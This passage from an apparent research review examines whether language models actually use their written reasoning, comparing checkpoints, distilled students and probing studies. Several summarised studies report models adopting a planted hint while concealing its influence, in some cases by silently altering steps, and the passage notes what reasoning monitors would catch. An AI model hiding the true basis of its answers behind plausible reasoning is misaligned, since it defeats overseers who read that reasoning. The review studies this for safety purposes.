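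In the crossover experiment, Dalton took 77 problems on which all three checkpoints had written a complete trace. Each checkpoint was given every trace by teacher forcing, up to the final answer, and then produced its own answer. The three checkpoints did about equally well when given the same writer's traces, and all three did better with traces from the final checkpoint than with traces from the SFT or DPO checkpoint. The final checkpoint's advantage therefore came from the text it wrote, which the earlier checkpoints could use about as well.

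An appendix gives exact figures for a similar replay that used only the SFT and final checkpoints. The replay covers 100 easier sums, 64 with two-digit numbers and 36 with four-digit numbers.

| Reader | With SFT's reasoning | With the final checkpoint's reasoning | With no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Final | 91% | 95% | 98% |

Reading the final checkpoint's reasoning instead of the SFT checkpoint's raised the SFT checkpoint's accuracy by 7 points and the final checkpoint's by 4. The 3-point difference between these gains could be due to chance (95% interval −8 to 1).

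Both checkpoints did best with no reasoning at all (last column), so the final checkpoint's reasoning was better only in that it lowered accuracy less than SFT's. The readers' accuracy also closely tracked the accuracy of the text, which ended in the right answer 90 times when SFT wrote it and 97 times when the final checkpoint did. A complete trace of an addition nearly contains the answer, so two readers could score the same because both copy it, even if other parts of their computation have changed. Dalton leaves open whether the readers calculate from the text, check against it or extract the answer.

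Ten of the SFT checkpoint's traces reached a wrong answer on sums that both checkpoints got right without reasoning. Given these traces, the SFT checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final checkpoint seven times. In 17 of 20 cases, then, the model relied on the written reasoning and got wrong a sum it could do unaided.

The final checkpoint's three recoveries are the clearest sign in the replay that it treats the same words differently from the SFT checkpoint. But if each recovery were equally likely to come from either checkpoint, all three would come from the same one a quarter of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because the SFT checkpoint was reading its own mistakes and the final checkpoint was reading another model's.

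When Dalton cut the reasoning two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, accuracy was only 17–22%, although the same models scored 98–99% with no reasoning. On the 77 crossover problems, accuracy started high, dropped after the opening steps and recovered near the end, whichever checkpoint read the trace. Dalton suggests that unfinished working pulls the model's output towards intermediate quantities. A truncation test on this task would therefore show a strong dependence on text the model didn't need, and the dependence would look about the same before and after reinforcement learning.

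### Inside the readers

Similar answers could still come from different computations, so Dalton also trained linear probes to predict the carries from the internal activations of the SFT and final checkpoints. The probes were about equally accurate in both. At the last token of the prompt, averaged over layers, they identified the incoming carry 71.1% of the time in SFT and 73.8% in the final checkpoint, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, the figures were 57.2% and 60.8%, close to that baseline. The evidence for stable carry information therefore comes mostly from the prompt and the answer, and there is little from the middle of the reasoning, where a change in the computation would matter most.

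Dalton then tried to control the carry by changing the model's activations, using pairs of sums in which flipping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method, distributed alignment search, learns which part of an activation to swap between the two sums. On 64 new pairs, it produced the exact predicted answer once for SFT (1.6%) and eight times for the final checkpoint (12.5%). These rates are too low for the method to have isolated the carry. Activation patching over the eight tokens before the column never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

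Dalton also patched activations from one checkpoint into the other to test whether the two represent carries compatibly. In 15 pairs of sums with natural reasoning, patching at layer 27 raised the log-probability of the predicted digit relative to the original digit by 0.21 to 0.38. The effect did not detectably depend on which checkpoint produced the activations and which received them. The sample is small and exploratory, and the same patches had failed on the controlled sums, but the result gives no sign that post-training replaced one representation of carries with another.

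The checkpoints did differ when Dalton hid parts of the reasoning from them. Dalton divided 202 traces into 5,598 short units, such as a heading or a single calculation. As a checkpoint read a fixed trace, Dalton blocked every later position from attending to one unit and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For each token, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

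where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w, p is the model's normal prediction and q is its prediction with the unit hidden. A unit's importance is the average of D over the later unit it affects most or over the final answer, whichever is larger.

Units that apply a carry or split a number into digits had higher importance in the DPO and final checkpoints than in the SFT checkpoint. Formatting and repetitions of the problem scored low in all three. Since the words were identical, the difference must come from the weights.

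The larger effect in later checkpoints may, however, come from sharper predictions rather than greater use of the text. Hiding a unit changed predictions for the next unit by 0.751 nats (the natural-log unit of divergence) in SFT and 1.424 in the final checkpoint. For units at least eleven places later, it changed them by 0.011 and 0.022. The effect roughly doubled at both distances, which suggests a general rise. If hiding a carry lowers the probability of the right digit from 88% to 12%, and one other digit takes up the difference, the divergence is 1.5 nats. Another model could do exactly the same calculation but double the log-odds of its output. Its probability would then fall from 98% to 2%, a divergence of 3.8 nats. The subtraction results also fit a general rise. The DPO and final checkpoints again scored higher throughout, and the difference for borrows was less marked than it had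 been for carries.

Dalton also measured the effect on answers by having each checkpoint continue from the same opening, written by the final checkpoint, with part of it hidden. Hiding the line that applied a carry harmed the answers little more than hiding a random line, apparently because the line before it usually stated the carry too. Kang and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy in three-digit sums. Dalton then hid both lines and compared the result with hiding a random pair.

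| Checkpoint | Nothing hidden | Both carry lines hidden | Random pair hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Final | 92.9% | 53.6% | 78.6% |

When the carry lines were hidden, SFT dropped 32 points and the final checkpoint 25, compared with the random pair. By this measure, SFT depended on the written carries at least as much as the final checkpoint did, despite its lower importance scores. Dalton's main measure counts only changes to the digit in the affected column. On that measure, the effect is clear for the final checkpoint and uncertain for SFT, but a difference between them is not established. The samples are also small. Dalton describes 51 problems, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/28.

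A model can be sensitive to written reasoning without using it well. The DPO checkpoint's predictions depended on the carry statements nearly as strongly as the final checkpoint's did, but it was the only checkpoint that was less accurate with reasoning than without.

Dalton's experiments thus found similar answers from identical text and a greater sensitivity to some of its parts. They did not identify a new mechanism, but they could have missed one. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, showed that fine-tuning can work through the hidden states at words that stay the same. For every token it has read, a transformer stores "keys" and "values", the data that attention uses later. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. They then had each original model generate an answer from the stored data of its fine-tuned version, and each fine-tuned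 model generate one from the stored data of the original.

When the original model used the fine-tuned model's stored data for the prompt, it answered in German or refused harmless requests, as the fine-tuned model had learned to do. The two Qwen models also began to write out a chain of thought when told not to. The fine-tuned model lost most of these behaviors when it used the original's data. Skills such as extracting records from text depended mostly on which model's weights generated the answer.

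Two checkpoints can read the same prompt and store different data. In Dalton's crossover, each checkpoint read the trace with its own weights, so the experiment could not separate how a checkpoint encodes the reasoning from how it uses the result. Swapping only the data stored at the reasoning tokens between checkpoints would separate them. Loos and Eberle's findings may not carry over directly, because the effects they found were concentrated at a few prompt tokens that were identical in every training example. Their models also seemed to depend less on the stored data when trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

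### When each model writes its own text

Most comparisons of reasoning training let each model write its own trace, so they have the same difficulty as Lobo and colleagues' results. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes with DeepSeek's R1-distilled models of the same architecture. At each step, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 in the hidden states, and searched the text to see whether it had already stated that answer. Their alignment score is the share of steps at which the two checks agree.

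Reasoning training had no consistent effect on this score. Compared with the Qwen models, the DeepSeek models scored 0.005 lower at 7 billion parameters, 0.056 higher at 14 billion and 0.106 lower at 32 billion. Nearly all of the difference at 32 billion came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the Qwen model scored 0.897 and the DeepSeek model scored 0.231. Without MMLU-Pro, the difference was 0.012.

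The MMLU-Pro scores look suspicious. Four of the nine models in the study scored about 0.9, and the other five scored between 0.13 and 0.25. Qwen2.5-14B was in the low group, while the 7B and 32B versions were in the high one. The answers on MMLU-Pro are option letters, so a small difference in how a model lists the options could change whether the search counts the answer as stated from the start. That seems a more likely cause of the gap than a difference in how the models reason.

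Li and colleagues put more weight on the kinds of mismatch. At 32 billion parameters, what they call confabulated steps, where the text continues but the answer's probability barely moves, fell from 57.6% of mismatches to 37.4%. Contradictory states, where hidden states and text strongly conflict, rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. The number of confabulated steps hardly changed, from 10,096 to 9,674, so their share fell mainly because contradictory states increased sixfold, from 1,246 to 7,480. That increase may reflect a real change in computation, but a model that writes more before stating its answer also has more points at which its hidden states can be ahead of the text.

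The logit lens itself may behave differently after training. Dalton used a related tool, fitted to Olmo-3's base model, to examine hidden states just before a written carry. When Dalton decoded the final checkpoint's states with the base model's output layer, the carry had a median rank of 2 among all possible tokens. Decoding the same states with the final checkpoint's own output layer gave a median rank of 49,591. Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with other tools. In the four cases they tested, it agreed almost perfectly with a tool they trained for each layer. It disagreed with another tool on about a quarter of steps.

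In a 2026 case study, Arav Dhoot tested Olmo-3's pretrained base model and its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. Dhoot had earlier tested eleven finished models with hints that require computation to use. For the Olmo-3 study, Dhoot chose 100 MMLU-Pro questions that the base model could usually answer, planted a wrong answer in a metadata tag, and collected 20 responses per question from each checkpoint. A judging model recorded whether each response adopted the planted answer and, if so, whether its reasoning concealed that answer's influence.

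The base model followed the hint in about one response in ten. The rate nearly doubled in the SFT checkpoint, fell slightly in the DPO checkpoint and was lowest in the final checkpoint. Concealment was least common in the SFT checkpoint, where 43% of the responses that followed the hint concealed it. That share rose above 50% in the DPO checkpoint and stayed above 50% in the final one. A smaller replication on GPQA showed broadly the same pattern.

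Dhoot's descriptions of the responses suggest how the reasoning changed. In SFT, about half of the described responses derived the right answer, noted that the metadata disagreed, and then gave the metadata's answer instead. In DPO, 42% silently altered a constant, a sign or a step so that the working led to the planted answer. The DPO text would look more like honest reasoning to a reader, but the altered steps may well be how the hint reached the answer, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards to a cosine. In that case, the reasoning became a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer, though the answer depended on it no less than before.

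The concealment rate can also rise without any open response becoming a concealed one, because it is calculated only over responses that follow the hint. If the share of responses following the hint fell from 20% to 17% while the concealment rate rose from 43% to 52%, concealed responses would stay at about 9 in 100 and open ones would fall from 11 to 8. Training might only have taught the model not to follow the hint in cases where it would otherwise have followed it openly. The silent alterations suggest that this is not the whole explanation, though their frequency is a language model's estimate.

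The base model had the highest concealment rate, but for trivial reasons. In 85% of its "concealing" responses, it ran on for thousands of characters, often repeating the question. In others, it wrote no reasoning or gave the answer before the reasoning.

### States that follow the text

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, make a more ambitious claim about what training changes. They argue that reasoning training reorganizes a model's internal dynamics into distinct modes, such as one for setting up a problem and another for checking it. They took the hidden state at the end of every sentence in a trace and compressed it to a short vector zₜ. They then modeled how this vector moves from one sentence to the next:

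zₜ₊₁ = A_s zₜ + b_s + noise.

The matrix A_s and the vector b_s depend on a discrete state s, which either stays the same or switches after each sentence. Fitting the model gives the number of states in effective use, K; the probability p of staying in the current state; and a measure of "transition structure", the average distance between the switching probabilities and a uniform distribution. The table compares ordinary models with their reasoning-trained counterparts.

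| Pair | States in use, K | Persistence, p | Transition structure | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 / QwQ 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Harrasse and colleagues call the rise in transition structure their most consistent result because it appears in all four pairs. But it adds little information beyond the other two columns. If a model with K states stays in its current state with probability p and otherwise moves to any other state with equal probability, the distance from uniform is exactly p − 1/K. The last column gives the value of this expression, which is within 0.02 of the reported distance in every case. The table therefore shows two different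 changes. The number of states increases in the smaller Qwen models, while persistence increases in Llama and the largest pair.

Both changes could come from the text. A reasoning model writes in recognizable stages, and the network computes its hidden states from that text. Harrasse and colleagues found that the pattern survived when they kept only problems that both models solved, and that shuffling the sentences destroyed it. These controls rule out correctness as the cause and show that order matters, but the order belongs to the text as much as to the network. When they fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 of R1's traces, the number of states on MATH-500 rose from 2 to 9 in the first quarter of training, while the model was also learning to write like R1. Having both models read the same traces would show how much of the difference remains.

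They also steered a base model's hidden states towards the transitions of its reasoning-trained counterpart, and the base model then solved some problems it had consistently failed. This is evidence that the hidden states influence performance. But on problems a model always gets wrong, any disturbance can only raise its score. The steered model also wrote different text, which may have produced the improvement.

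### Better text, greater skill or a new format

Olmo-3's improvement at addition is explained more by better reasoning text than by greater skill. On the 290 problems that both SFT and the final checkpoint finished, immediate answers were right 86.6% of the time in SFT and 86.9% in the final checkpoint, so there is no sign that reinforcement learning strengthened the ability to add without writing. After reasoning, accuracy was 89.0% in SFT and 93.1% in the final checkpoint. The estimated extra benefit from reasoning, 3.8 points, is uncertain (95% interval −2.1 to 9.7), but the crossover suggests that it came from better text. Xin's base and post-trained Qwen3 models followed edited steps about equally often from 4 billion parameters upward, so they also give no sign of a general shift in reliance on written reasoning.

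Format affected accuracy much more than skill did. When Dalton asked for ordinary answers, accuracy was 81.6% for SFT and 85.9% for the final checkpoint. When Dalton asked for the digits of the answer in reverse order, accuracy was 22.7% for SFT and 56.9% for the final checkpoint. Separating the digits of the question with vertical bars reversed the ranking, with 62.5% for SFT and 56.3% for the final checkpoint. The problems differed between formats, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A big difference between two checkpoints on a test may therefore mean only that one of them handles the test's format better.

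Hong and colleagues' multiplication experiment suggests that training can change a model's computation while its written reasoning stays nearly the same, but the reward in that experiment favored the change. Olmo-3's ordinary post-training included a large amount of worked mathematics at every stage, which presumably encourages a model to use written steps. Lobo and colleagues' answer-only training gives a model practice in answering without them, so it seems more likely to build a direct path from question to answer. A crossover test of their models would give traces from the original Llama, some with planted errors, to both the original and the fine-tuned version. If the fine-tuned version followed fewer of the errors and still solved the problems, fine-tuning would have changed how it reads traces, even if it had also become worse at writing them.

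## Students that copy a teacher's reasoning through distillation

A distilled student usually learns only from its teacher's text, so it may write much the same reasoning as the teacher but reach its answers differently.

A student can learn to match its teacher's predictions but compute them differently. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with its 6-layer student DistilGPT2. They disabled components in each model to find which ones mattered for continuing a number sequence scattered through filler text ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2"). The student merged some of the teacher's functions into single components, depended more heavily on fewer components, and had no counterpart to one of the teacher's early attention heads, which detects similar items. However, neither model wrote out any reasoning. A reasoning teacher gives its student more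 to imitate, because the text spells out intermediate steps.

### Tracing a choice to a few attention heads

In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied a teacher model, Qwen3-14B, that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Its prompt contains 5,651 possible codes, and it reasons in text before listing the few that apply. It writes each code one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. In N18.9, the first letter gives a broad clinical area and the later characters narrow it down. Saha Roy also singled out "contrastive" choices, where a code first differs from a similar one named earlier in the reasoning, such as the 9 in N18.9 when N18.1 came before it.

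The strength of a choice is measured by its margin, which is the score of the character written minus the combined score of its competitors. To test how much the margin depends on each of the teacher's 1,600 attention heads, Saha Roy replaced the head's output with its average over the document. Saha Roy also copied the outputs of a set of heads into a run on another patient's summary, at a point where the model chose a different character, to test how much of the original choice those heads can restore. A restoration score of 0 means the set restores none of the choice, and 1 means it restores as much as all 1,600 heads together.

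Some heads affect the output everywhere. At positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, the same procedure flagged 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful, so Saha Roy subtracted each head's effect there before ranking the heads.

Each kind of choice had its own ranking of heads. The rankings overlapped only partly, but each stayed the same for every document. The top eight heads for each kind accounted for 62% of the margin for first letters, 78% for later characters and 63% for contrastive choices. Copying the top 40 heads for each kind into another patient's summary restored 86%, 79% and 85%, while copying 40 random heads restored at most 4%.

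One of the contrastive heads placed 33% of its attention on earlier mentions of the similar code, compared with 2% for random heads, and blocking that attention removed the head's effect, so the model might be comparing the two codes. But Saha Roy found no detectable difference between replacing the earlier mention with a filler and replacing it with another code, so the edit may just have disrupted the text. In an audit, only 35% of the earlier mentions were alternatives that the model had rejected, and most of the others were items in a list.

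In 36% of cases, the model would already name the code's correct first letter if forced to answer before it reached the code, typically seven tokens early. A separate group of heads in the middle layers made this possible, partly by attending to the discharge summary. Saha Roy disabled those heads over the tokens in between but left the teacher's words there in place. The margin at the letter itself then fell only 23% as much as the margin of the forced answer. The model apparently settles the letter again when it writes the code, using other heads, some of which attend mostly to the reasoning. An answer forced out of a model early therefore does not always determine what it writes, which is another reason for caution about truncation tests.

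### Teaching a student where to look

Ordinary distillation trains the student to predict each token of the teacher's text. Saha Roy's method, MISTILL, also penalizes the student for looking in different places from the teacher when the teacher makes a choice. Both models read the teacher's text by teacher forcing, and the student minimizes

L = L_text + λ Σ_g avg_q [KL(a_T ‖ a_S) + (m_S c_S − m_T c_T)²].

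L_text is the ordinary distillation loss. The sum has one term for first letters and one for later characters (including contrastive ones), and each term averages over the tokens q where the teacher makes that kind of choice. The subscripts T and S stand for teacher and student. The distribution a describes how a model's most important heads divide their attention among stretches of text, such as one line of the code list or one sentence of the reasoning. KL is the divergence that Dalton used, so the first part of the bracket grows when the student's attention differs from the teacher's. In the second part, m is the share of attention on text that bears directly on the choice, and c is how much the heads contribute to the margin. Their product links the student's attention to its choice. The weight λ was 0.1 in the main runs.

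Saha Roy trained two students on 493 of the teacher's traces, using a shortlist of codes instead of the full list. After training, Saha Roy identified each student's own top 40 heads and repeated the restoration test on 150 new summaries. The task score, micro-F1, falls when codes are missed or wrongly assigned. "32-bit" training keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small updates are not lost to rounding.

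| Student | Training | Contrastive choice restored | Later characters restored | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | None | 0.416 | 0.809 | 0.003 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Text, 16-bit | 0.476 | 0.867 | 0.055 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Text, 32-bit | 0.532 | 0.724 | 0.130 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Text and attention, 16-bit | 0.771 | 0.864 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-4B | Text, 16-bit | 0.839 | 0.758 | 0.143 |
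| Qwen3-4B | Text, 32-bit | 0.859 | 0.725 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3-4B | Text and attention, 16-bit | 0.872 | 0.735 | 0.149 |

In SmolLM3-3B, training on the text raised the restoration of contrastive choices only a little, from 0.416 to between 0.476 and 0.532. With attention supervision, it reached 0.771, but this gain was limited to contrastive choices. Qwen3-4B, which is from the teacher's family, had little room to improve, and its gain over text training was 0.027 in a document-by-document comparison.

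With 16-bit training, Saha Roy detected no difference in task score between text training and attention supervision. For SmolLM3-3B, this is weak evidence that attention supervision does no harm, because neither 16-bit student did the task well. The student trained on text gave a usable answer for 38% of the summaries, and the one with attention supervision did so for 29%. In Qwen3-4B with 32-bit training, attention supervision at the original weight lowered the task score from 0.187 to 0.165. At a tenth of that weight, the score was 0.176, and Saha Roy no longer detected a difference from text training.

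A high restoration score means that a few heads account for much of a model's choice, but they may not work the way the teacher's heads do. The teacher's leading contrastive heads placed 26% of their attention on the code already written. In SmolLM3-3B, the figure was 15% after 16-bit text training and 44% with attention supervision, which overshot the teacher. Supervising the 40 student heads that most opposed the right choice also worked at least as well as supervising the 40 that most favored it. The choice of teacher heads did matter, since targets built from unselected heads left the student at about the level of text training.

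Saha Roy does not claim that the student copied the teacher's algorithm, and a preregistered test found no sign that it did. In 33 cases with altered clinical evidence, attention supervision did not detectably improve how well the student's choices followed the change. The sample is small, but a larger comparison gave a consistent result. On 260 of 264 discharge summaries, the student with attention supervision attended more to the passages that human coders had marked as evidence. Yet it did not depend on them noticeably more, since deleting them weakened its first-letter choices hardly more than it weakened those of the student trained on text alone.

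Two attempts to extend the method, to multi-step questions and to programming, found no advantage over text distillation. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) takes a more direct approach, training the student's internal components to match corresponding ones in the teacher, and reports that mechanisms can transfer this way. Developers who have only the teacher's text can't use either method, because both require access to its internals.

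### Students that answer badly without writing

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked how much distilled models depend on their written reasoning. They compared the answers each model gave before and after it wrote out its reasoning, using nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Three of the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and two, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

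The distilled students changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their reasoning, while the other models' answers are often fixed before they begin to write. The table shows the accuracy of three models of the same size before and after reasoning, on five of the nine sets.

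| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 19% → 86% |
| StrategyQA | 69% → 78% | 73% → 81% | 47% → 78% |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87% → 82% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 86% |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34% → 36% | 40% → 93% | 37% → 80% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36% → 47% | 40% → 64% | 38% → 61% |

On CommonsenseQA, the distilled student's first answers were no better than random guesses. Each question has five options, so a random guess differs from any later answer 80% of the time, and a high rate of change was almost inevitable. That high rate shows that the student had not given its final answer at the start, but it doesn't show how the reasoning led to that answer.

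The student's low starting score is odd, because the same model got 86% of the reading-comprehension questions right without reasoning. It could still answer directly, and it seems unlikely that it lacks knowledge as basic as where revolving doors are found. Its training always placed a long chain of thought before the answer, so it may just handle some requests for an immediate answer badly. A probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used could show whether its hidden states favored the right option from the start.

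Format cannot explain everything, because the two smaller students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were close to chance without reasoning on most of the sets. On the analytical-reasoning questions, which require finding an arrangement that satisfies a list of rules, QwQ-32B gained 53 points and the distilled 32B student gained 43. Evidently QwQ-32B did not have its answers to these questions before reasoning either. Its low average rate of change comes partly from questions it could already answer without reasoning.

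Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured each model's confidence in its final answer as its reasoning progressed. Confidence mostly stayed flat in the instruction-tuned models but rose in the distilled students, often sharply at the last step. They take this rise as a sign that the whole chain was necessary. But the last step often states the answer, so a model that merely copied the answer from there would show the same jump.

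The students relied on their written reasoning, but this did not make them more likely to disclose what had influenced their answers. When a tag in the prompt's metadata had swayed its answer, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B acknowledged the tag about 2% of the time on CommonsenseQA and never on GPQA. QwQ-32B did so 72% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 33% on GPQA. Yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's confidence in the answer the tag suggested grew as it wrote, so the tag seems to have worked through reasoning that did not mention it. QwQ-32B was usually confident in the suggested answer from the start, even when it went on to acknowledge the tag. A monitor that looked for mentions of the tag would therefore have detected its influence more often in QwQ-32B, even though that model depended less on its written reasoning.

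### Mazes solved with another maze's reasoning

If students learn a method from the reasoning they copy, wrong or irrelevant reasoning should make them perform worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. The reasoning in the training data was a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm. The log records every cell the search considers and its estimated distance to the goal, and a program can check each line.

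One model was trained on 500,000 mazes with their correct logs and solutions. A second was trained on the same mazes and solutions, but each log came from a different maze. A third was trained on the solutions without logs. On new mazes of the same type, they solved 79.9%, 83.3% and 10.0% respectively. With a second type of maze, the model trained on swapped logs solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct logs.

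The model trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log of its own. It typically started its search in the wrong place or went through a wall, and then gave a correct path for the maze in the prompt. A log unrelated to the maze contains no information about where the walls are, so the model must have gotten that information directly from the prompt. The logs kept their usual form, so someone who could not see the maze would have found nothing wrong with them.

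This result does not show how the irrelevant logs helped. They may have given the network extra passes to work on the maze, as filler tokens do in some models, or they may have helped only during training, by teaching the model how cells connect. Valmeekam and colleagues varied the logs that a model learned from, not the log it reads when it answers, so their comparison cannot separate these explanations. It also does not show that the model trained on correct logs ignores them. They found that mixing correct and swapped logs lowered accuracy until most of the logs were swapped. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, which would make sense if a model can learn either to use logs or to ignore them but performs worse when it cannot distinguish correct logs from swapped ones.

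Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct paths. On one type of maze, this raised the accuracy of a model trained on correct logs from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid log fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. In every 100 mazes, correct answers with a valid log went from about 36 to 33, while those with an invalid log went from about 4 to 31. The whole improvement therefore came from answers with invalid logs. A single error makes a long log invalid, so many of these logs may have been mostly sound. Still, one would expect this pattern if training strengthened a computation that goes directly from the maze to the answer while the text kept its form.

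A further test, on the pretrained Qwen3-8B, goes against these results, although Valmeekam and colleagues regard it as largely consistent with them. Trained on solutions alone, this model already solved 99.7% of the standard mazes. On mazes with long corridors, which it had not trained on, it scored 78.2%. Training with correct logs raised that score to 99.3%, but training with swapped logs, whose reasoning was irrelevant, did not help (76.6%).

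### Wrong facts and wrong digits

Pretrained students show the same dependence on the task when they learn to answer questions about a passage. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained two small models on short traces that name the question type and the relevant facts. One version used correct traces, and another used traces that named the wrong type and facts, followed by the right final answer. The table gives the students' accuracy on new questions.

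| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

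The clearest results are from bAbI, where neither student ever named the right facts after training on incorrect traces, yet Qwen3-1.7B answered 95.2% of the questions correctly. It evidently got its answers from the passage, as it must have when trained on answers alone. On the other two datasets, students trained on incorrect traces still picked out the right facts in 44–74% of cases, so their reasoning was less wrong than the experiment was designed to make it.

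In mathematics, a student is less able to go directly from question to answer. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.9% on grade-school word problems after training on a teacher's traces, but only 6.1% after training on the final answers. It scored 13.6% after training on traces that the experimenters had rewritten and meant to be useless to a student.

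Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) seem at first to contradict this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from a reasoning model, some of them deliberately damaged, and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
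| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly matters. The drop in accuracy between 70% and 100% random digits suggests a different reading. When 70% of digits are random, a given digit is still right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07, so a student that favors the most likely digit would still write correct numbers. When every digit is random, the student has only noise to learn from, and its accuracy collapses. The experiment therefore shows that a capable student can learn from flawed examples, but it does not show that the student's answers are independent of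 the numbers it writes. The collapse suggests that the answers depend on those numbers.

### Correct reasoning written backwards

Training data can also contain reasoning that has no visible errors but was written to reach a known answer. When a teacher cannot solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how training on such reasoning affects a student. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems with and without seeing the answer, kept only the correct solutions, and trained a copy of the model on each set.

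The copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the original model. The copy trained on solutions written towards a known answer scored 78.9%, and on competition problems the gap widened to 27 points. Training on ordinary solutions cut to the same length did not lower scores, so length was not the cause.

The backward solutions tended to state the answer early, and the student learned to do the same. It stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other copy. Lee and colleagues then took the solutions that stated the answer earliest and deleted only the line where it first appeared. Training on the edited solutions raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

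The student had learned to write as though it already knew the answer, even though it did not. Post-hoc reasoning lowered its accuracy on hard mathematics, which a developer would notice. Accuracy did not fall on two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, so a developer would have no such warning there. Lee and colleagues say this is because these questions need little derivation. That fits GPQA poorly, since reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on GPQA by 24 points in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests. Perhaps committing to an answer early does less harm when the options are listed.

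### Stronger, weaker or left to the task

Distillation on sound reasoning seems to make a student need its written reasoning more, since R1's smaller students do little better than guessing without it. It is less certain whether they also follow the text more closely. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed few of the errors that Jia and Mu planted, but it may not have needed the steps they edited.

Whether a student uses the content of its reasoning depends more on the task and the traces. If the prompt gives it another way to reach the answer, as in the bAbI stories, the student can learn to write false reasoning and still answer correctly. Hard mathematics problems offer no such alternative, so a student that doesn't use its reasoning answers them less accurately. Distillation is therefore most likely to teach a student to write reasoning it doesn't use on questions it could have answered without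 that reasoning.

Few studies give the student the same text before and after distillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) did, and compared which sentences Llama-3.2-3B and its teacher attended to in the same 128 traces. Agreement rose by 0.04 to 0.10 in all four comparisons, from starting values between 0.23 and 0.70. Much of the agreement was therefore present before the student learned from this teacher. Saha Roy's deletion test also suggests that a model can attend to a passage without depending on it. A crossover test with planted errors would be more decisive.

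## What decoupling would mean for monitoring

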